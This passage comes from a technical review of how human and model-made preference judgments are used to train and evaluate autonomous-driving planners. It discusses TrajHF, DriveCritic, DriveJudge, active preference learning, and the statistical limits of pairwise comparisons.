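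The number of scenes affects how far the smaller gains can be trusted. Suppose scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10. The average over 479 scenes then has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{479} \approx 0.09$. For the 63 rated scenes that Rowe and colleagues held back for one of their experiments, it would be 0.25. Comparing two policies on the same scenes reduces the uncertainty, but the study reports no error bars or repeated training runs. The gain of 0.55 from copying is probably real, but the difference of 0.15 between human and model-made pairs could be due to chance.

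The choice of scenes can shift scores by more than that. Poutine's imitation-only version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes and 7.91 on the test scenes, a gap of 0.21. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues caution against comparing their 8.16 with the public leaderboard, because their policy had different training data and inputs.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and how the scenario is presented, and that training on a reward can overfit a benchmark's thresholds. With RFS as the reward, for example, a policy gains nothing from improving a plan already inside the best trust region. VL-DPO's model-made pairs avoid this particular problem because Gemini never receives the thresholds.

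A larger limitation is that every RFS in this comparison comes from an open-loop test, so the scores do not show whether training on pairs helps with covariate shift. Waymo used this kind of test because simulating realistic camera images was too expensive. In one example, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The pretrained and copying policies hold back, while the policy that also trained on model-made pairs plans to move on sooner, closer to what the raters preferred. The test can't show what that policy would do next if the pedestrian turned around, even though its plan looks like better driving.

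## Pairwise judgments of driving, and why developers seldom train on them

Waymo's raters scored trajectories one at a time, and researchers later derived pairs from the scores. A few other projects have asked people directly which of two drives is better. They mostly used the answers to estimate what a passenger wants, to test finished planners, or to train software that judges driving. Published work that trains a car's driving policy on people's choices between clips is hard to find.

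### Choosing which pair to show

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated car to learn what a particular person considers good driving. They point out that some behavior, such as an aggressive maneuver, is difficult to demonstrate or to rate with a number. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) contrasts asking someone to rate a maneuver's safety from 1 to 10 with asking whether it is more or less safe than another.

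The reward in this method is a weighted sum of a few features that software measures, such as the car's speed or its distance from other cars. Let $\phi(A)$ be the list of feature values for drive $A$ and $w$ the list of weights. The chance that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot(\phi(A)-\phi(B))}} .$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a very simple reward. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out how the program learns $w$:

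1. Start with many candidate lists of weights.
2. Show the person two drives and ask which they prefer.
3. Make the candidates that predicted the answer more plausible and the others less plausible.
4. Find the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidates, show it, and repeat.

In step 4 the program cannot know what the person will say, so it looks for a pair that is useful either way:

$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(A \succ B \mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(B \succ A \mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

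Suppose the person never makes mistakes. If half the remaining candidates predict $A$ and half predict $B$, either answer rules out half of them, and ten such answers leave about one candidate in a thousand. If 95% predict $A$, the likely answer, $A$, rules out only 5%.

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found the desired reward faster this way than when the program did not choose the pairs or did not build them from scratch. They then tried the method on real people. The method's main practical drawback is that the person has to wait while the program computes the next pair, so Bıyık and Sadigh prepared ten pairs at a time. The ten most informative pairs tend to be nearly identical, so their best-known variant repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs in a larger pool and drops the less informative one.

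The method needs few answers because it only has to learn the weights of features that an engineer has already picked. If a passenger dislikes cars that creep toward a crosswalk, and no feature measures creeping, more questions won't help the method learn that preference.

### The style people drive and the style they want

If people wanted a car to drive exactly as they do, recordings of their own driving would show how it should drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 15 students wanted this. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. On a later visit, they rode as passengers while the car drove parts of the course in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. To keep the students from recognizing their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled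 the order and smoothed the jitter in their steering.

On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four driving tasks. On each task, between 80% and 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was.

The study had only 15 students, most of them under 25. The significance test treated each student's choice on each task as a separate data point, as if about 60 people had taken part. The difference was clear on only two of the tasks. The students could choose only among the styles on offer, so the study doesn't show which style they would have liked best.

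By contrast, *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, a news item from Florida Atlantic University, describes another study, in which people who trusted self-driving cars wanted one that matched their own driving. Their scores for how aggressively they drove and how aggressively they wanted the car to drive did not differ significantly, although this does not prove that the two were equal.

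The finding by Basu and colleagues implies that a car trained by behavior cloning to drive like an ordinary person may feel too aggressive to its passengers. Developers can address this with comparisons or by selecting which clips to train on. Tesla's labelers looked for clips that would suit a five-star Uber driver, which moves the training data toward what passengers like.

### TrajHF: human feedback as a recorded path

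The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has come closest, at least in name, to training a planner as chatbot developers train their models. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their method TrajHF. The paper's problem statement describes people ranking trajectories and a reward that follows from the rankings. The reward in the method itself is

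$$R(x, x^*) = -\tfrac12\, d_{\text{avg}}(x, x^*) - \tfrac12\, d_{\text{end}}(x, x^*),$$

where $x$ is the planner's trajectory and $x^*$ is one that a human drove in the wanted style. The first term measures the average distance between the two paths, and the second measures the distance between their endpoints. For each scene, the planner generates eight trajectories, and reinforcement learning makes the ones closer to the recording more likely. The human feedback is therefore a demonstration, and nobody compares two clips to produce the reward.

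People's judgments were used earlier, when the team chose recordings. They wanted examples of aggressive driving, such as crossing into the oncoming lane to pass a slow vehicle. Most recordings show no clear style to label, and a first attempt at manual annotation proved inefficient. The team then sorted takeovers, where a human driver takes control from the system, into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These helped them write rules or train models to find similar scenes. Other rules picked the frames in which the driver began the important action, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips, compared with 487,812 in the original training data.

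Pairwise comparisons appear only in the final test. Five professional annotators saw trajectories from two planners for the same scene, without knowing which planner produced which, and chose the trajectory that better matched the desired style or called it a tie. In the table, "ADE" is the average over all the trajectories the planner generated.

| Training after imitation | ADE, aggressive clips | ADE, ordinary clips | Rated as good as or better than the original planner |
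|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.04 | – |
| Copying the aggressive recordings | 1.25 | 1.23 | 65.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 1.12 | 0.91 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning made better use of the same recordings than copying did, and it did not harm ordinary driving. The results in the last column are weaker than they appear, because ties count in the new planner's favor. The researchers had also hand-picked the 199 test clips because the original planner's style was wrong in them. The annotators judged which trajectory was more aggressive in the intended way, not which was better driving.

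Li and colleagues say they needed human judges because displacement error is a poor measure of style. Two trajectories can both overtake a cyclist and still be far apart because one is faster. Their reward has the same problem because it penalizes an overtaking path for being faster than the recorded one. If all five annotators judged every clip, the team collected 995 judgments of each new planner, slightly more than Christiano and colleagues needed to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Li and colleagues used their judgments only to test the planners.

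### DriveCritic: one annotator and 5,730 pairs

Song and colleagues built DriveCritic to find out where people disagree with the rule-based EPDMS score. It contains 5,730 pairs of trajectories from NAVSIM scenes. Each pair consists of the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed list.

There are two kinds of pair. In the first, one path leaves the lane center for too long but makes good progress, while the other keeps to the lane and scores at least 0.2 lower on progress, which is measured from 0 to 1. The human drove the first path in some of these pairs and the second in others, so a judge cannot succeed by always favoring the path that leaves the lane center. In the second kind, both paths score perfectly on every rule except progress, where the human scored 0.75 or less and the alternative scored at least 0.2 higher.

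| Test pairs | Number | Human's path preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (91.7%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60.4%) |
| Both | 1,166 | 912 (78.2%) |

The paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, made all 1,166 of these judgments. The author refined a written guideline while labeling, checked the labels against it, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. This makes the labels consistent, but they can't show how often a second person would agree.

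Song and colleagues labeled the 4,564 training pairs without having a person judge each one. They marked the human's path as the winner in all 2,626 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, because it had nearly always won such comparisons. GPT-5 labeled the other 1,938, using instructions based on the author's guideline. It had agreed with the author on 82% of the test pairs. If both methods' error rates carry over to the training set, about 570 of all the training labels, or one in eight, are wrong.

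The finished judge, a vision-language model that picks the better of two trajectories, agreed with the author 76% of the time. Always choosing the human driver's trajectory would have agreed 78% of the time. The model could not use that rule because software had shuffled the two trajectories, and the rule does not help compare two new planners. But the rule's 78% agreement shows that cloning the driver would already capture most of the author's preferences.

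Most of the exceptions are in the progress-only pairs. In 199 of those 503 pairs, the author thought the human had driven more slowly than necessary. Cloning would teach a policy to repeat this caution, so in these cases a comparison adds information that the recording does not contain.

### DriveJudge asks a yes-or-no question

NVIDIA, where Song had worked on DriveCritic as an intern, collected many more human labels for *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) without asking for new comparisons. The researchers searched more than 300,000 clips for moments when the human driver scored badly under the rules. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in that situation and wrote a short explanation. They labeled 10,732 segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second windows.

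The annotators called only 15.3% of the windows failures. The driving in the rest was reasonable, even though the researchers had picked these moments for their low rule scores. This evidence that fixed rules underrate good driving is much broader than DriveCritic's.

DriveJudge keeps the rules but lets a vision-language model decide which ones apply. If $s_m$ is the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ its usual weight and $g_m$ the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how relevant the rule is, the total is

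$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m} .$$

A car that moves over to pass a stopped van gets zero for lane keeping. If the model sets $g$ for lane keeping to 0, that score doesn't affect the result. To train the model, the researchers treated a rule as irrelevant wherever it gave a low score to driving that people had called reasonable.

DriveJudge scores a reasonable window higher than a failure about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. Its training used pairs only in a second stage, which rewarded the model for ranking two trajectories in the same order as the preference label. On DriveCritic's test pairs, DriveJudge was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than DriveCritic. Sun and colleagues had removed further ambiguous pairs for that test, leaving 862. If they began with all 1,166, about a quarter of the pairs that passed the first filter were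 still ambiguous.

They argue that a judge trained to pick a winner is less useful as a reward because it gives no score. Finding the best of 12 trajectories with such a judge takes at least 11 comparisons, and some planners consider thousands of trajectories. This objection applies to judges like DriveCritic but not to comparisons in general, since the reward model of Christiano and colleagues learned from comparisons and then gave every clip a score.

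### Free recordings and cheap substitutes

Cost is the best-documented reason developers do without human comparisons. Comma and Tesla get demonstrations from trips their customers were making anyway. Researchers have said that they replaced human judges to save labor. Song and colleagues used automatic labels so that they could cover the whole training set, and they criticize Waymo's rater scores as too expensive to extend. Xu and colleagues had Gemini choose among trajectories instead of human annotators. Computed rewards are cheaper still, and Yang and colleagues add that other researchers can easily reproduce them.

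Li Auto comes closest of any carmaker to giving this reason itself, but its engineers gave up on labeling by hand while searching for scenes with a clear driving style. They don't report trying comparisons for training and finding them too slow.

Cost alone may not explain why developers seldom train on these judgments. One person could label all 5,730 DriveCritic pairs in five to eight hours at the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues measured. Traffic scenes probably take longer, since the judge has to work out who has right of way and what everyone is about to do. At two minutes a pair, the job would take 191 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. A large company could easily afford that, and NVIDIA had people label 10,732 segments with written reasons.

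The benefit a developer gets for the money matters more. In the VL-DPO experiments on Waymo's data, copying top-rated trajectories helped more than training on model-made pairs alone. A developer who pays people to review difficult scenes may therefore do better to ask them for a good path to copy than for comparisons. This is an inference from one study, and no company has published such a calculation.

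### How much one answer can teach

Choosing between two clips gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from such answers very inefficient, because the program has to infer a complicated continuous function from a series of two-way choices. They therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations.

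An answer gives less than one bit if the learner could have guessed it. When one outcome has probability $p$, the average information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) .$$

Applied to the projects in this section, with the largest possible value where the real frequencies are unknown, this gives:

| Question | Information per answer |
|---|---|
| Which of two clips is better? | At most 1 bit |
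| DriveCritic, progress only (human wins 60.4%) | 0.97 bits |
| DriveCritic, lane keeping against progress (human wins 91.7%) | 0.41 bits |
| DriveJudge: is this driving reasonable? (15.3% failures) | 0.62 bits |
| Which of 12 trajectories is best? | At most 3.6 bits |
| Which of two clips is better, and which of seven features decided it? | At most 3.8 bits |

A model that already predicts the human driver will win gains less than half a bit of information from a typical lane-keeping pair. The researchers chose these scenes because they were difficult to score, so the winner would presumably be obvious even more often on an empty highway. DriveCritic also excluded pairs that were too close to call. Only the pairs between these extremes are worth a person's time, and someone has to find them first. Nobody has measured what share of ordinary driving would produce such pairs.

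The limit on information is mathematical, but it only partly explains why developers seldom train on comparisons. Sun and colleagues preferred DriveJudge's yes-or-no answers even though these carry less information than a well-chosen comparison. Recordings are also less informative than their size suggests. Picking one path from the 4,096 that TakeAD used could convey 12 bits, but if the policy already gives the driver's path a probability of 90%, seeing the driver take it adds only about 0.15 bits. A comparison in a difficult scene can provide more information than several seconds of routine driving.

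The number of answers a developer needs depends on what they are trying to learn. With seven features, only the ratios between the weights affect which clip wins, so there are six unknown numbers. Narrowing each to a tenth of its range takes $6\log_2 10 \approx 20$ bits, which requires at least 20 answers even if each one provides a full bit. Teaching a policy to handle many kinds of traffic through comparisons takes far more.

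People can also give more information in each answer. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred and which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their choice. In their lab study, people preferred a car that had learned from both answers to one that had learned from comparisons alone.

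The extra question also seemed to make the comparisons more reliable. Estimates from a pilot test with a few users imply that, when two drives differed in reward by 1, people picked the better one 83% of the time with plain comparisons and 99.6% with the added question. Part of this gap may come from the pairs shown, since the second program chose drives that differed in only one or two respects.

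### What a judge can't feel or see

Someone watching a video has to infer the hard braking that a passenger would feel. Song and colleagues left one of the comfort scores out of their analysis because comfort is subjective and difficult to judge by eye. Basu and colleagues warn that their stationary simulator may have affected how fast the drives seemed. One of their 15 participants complained about this, while the others got used to it.

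None of these studies compared judgments made on a screen with judgments made in a moving car, so the claim that poor comfort labels put developers off is an inference. Software can also measure acceleration and jerk directly, which makes human judges less necessary for assessing comfort. Comma's customers chose between two driving modes in their own cars, where they could feel the difference, but comma didn't train on their choices.

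The screen also doesn't show how traffic would have responded to the path the car didn't take. Suppose the human driver waited for a gap at a junction, and in the alternative the car pulls out two seconds earlier. Whether the alternative is better depends on whether the approaching driver would have braked. DriveCritic's annotator and Waymo's raters judged such paths against traffic that repeated its recorded movements, so they had to guess how other drivers would react or ignore their reactions.

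This limitation is well documented, and it gives recordings an advantage, because everyone in a recording actually reacted to the car. But it does not explain why developers prefer computed rewards to human comparisons, since software that scores a path against replayed traffic has the same limitation. A person might at least notice that the other driver had plenty of time to slow down.

### Where comparisons suit driving

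In their July 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe comparisons as easier to obtain in practice. Choosing between two paths is easier for a person than scoring them or demonstrating a difficult maneuver, but it is still more work than letting a car record an ordinary trip. Yang and colleagues list six methods that train driving policies on preferences, and they don't describe people comparing clips for any of them. The pairs come from sources such as safety rules, a vision-language model or takeovers.

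Yang and colleagues also caution that training on pairs may bring little improvement if the two trajectories don't involve a real trade-off, such as between comfort and safety. DriveCritic's progress-only pairs are closer to what Yang and colleagues recommend. Song and colleagues asked for comparisons because there is no accepted way to quantify such trade-offs, including how far a car should leave its lane to pass a stopped vehicle.

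Comparisons also suit driving style. A person may recognize a comfortable ride without being able to produce one, and Basu, Singhal and Dragan suggest that people may not know what they want until they see it. Developers could use comparisons to adjust a policy that already drives well to suit a particular passenger, which would take far fewer answers than teaching it to drive.

The best published example of human choices improving simulated road traffic concerns the vehicles around the self-driving car. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023), a traffic model generated five versions of what might happen next in each of 500 recorded scenes. People picked the most realistic version or said that none was realistic, in which case the recording counted as the winner. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices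 and used it to retrain the traffic model.

The best reward model used only 200 of the labeled examples. In one setting, the share of simulated vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%. The gains were smaller in other settings, and when the vehicles had to reach a set point, their movements became less realistic by the paper's statistical measure. The same reward model also improved two other traffic models. A computed penalty for crashes might have achieved much of this, but few rules could describe everything that makes traffic look real.

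This task avoids two of the problems with judging a car's own driving. All the vehicles in a version move together, so the judge doesn't have to imagine how the others would react. People can also judge realism from a video. Cao and colleagues thought anyone with driving experience could do the labeling after a brief introduction.

### What companies don't publish

The claim that developers seldom train driving policies on human comparisons covers only published work, and even there it has exceptions. Li and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a reward model for lane changes on pairs of trajectory segments, and Rahimi and Alahi explored preference data and a reward model for predicting vehicles' trajectories.

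Companies say much less about their own products. Former Tesla employees described labeling good and bad driving but not how Tesla uses the labels in training, and Waymo hasn't said whether its raters do similar work for its robotaxi software. Li Auto's paper describes a research method and doesn't say whether customers' cars use it. A company could collect thousands of comparisons from its test drivers every week without outsiders knowing.
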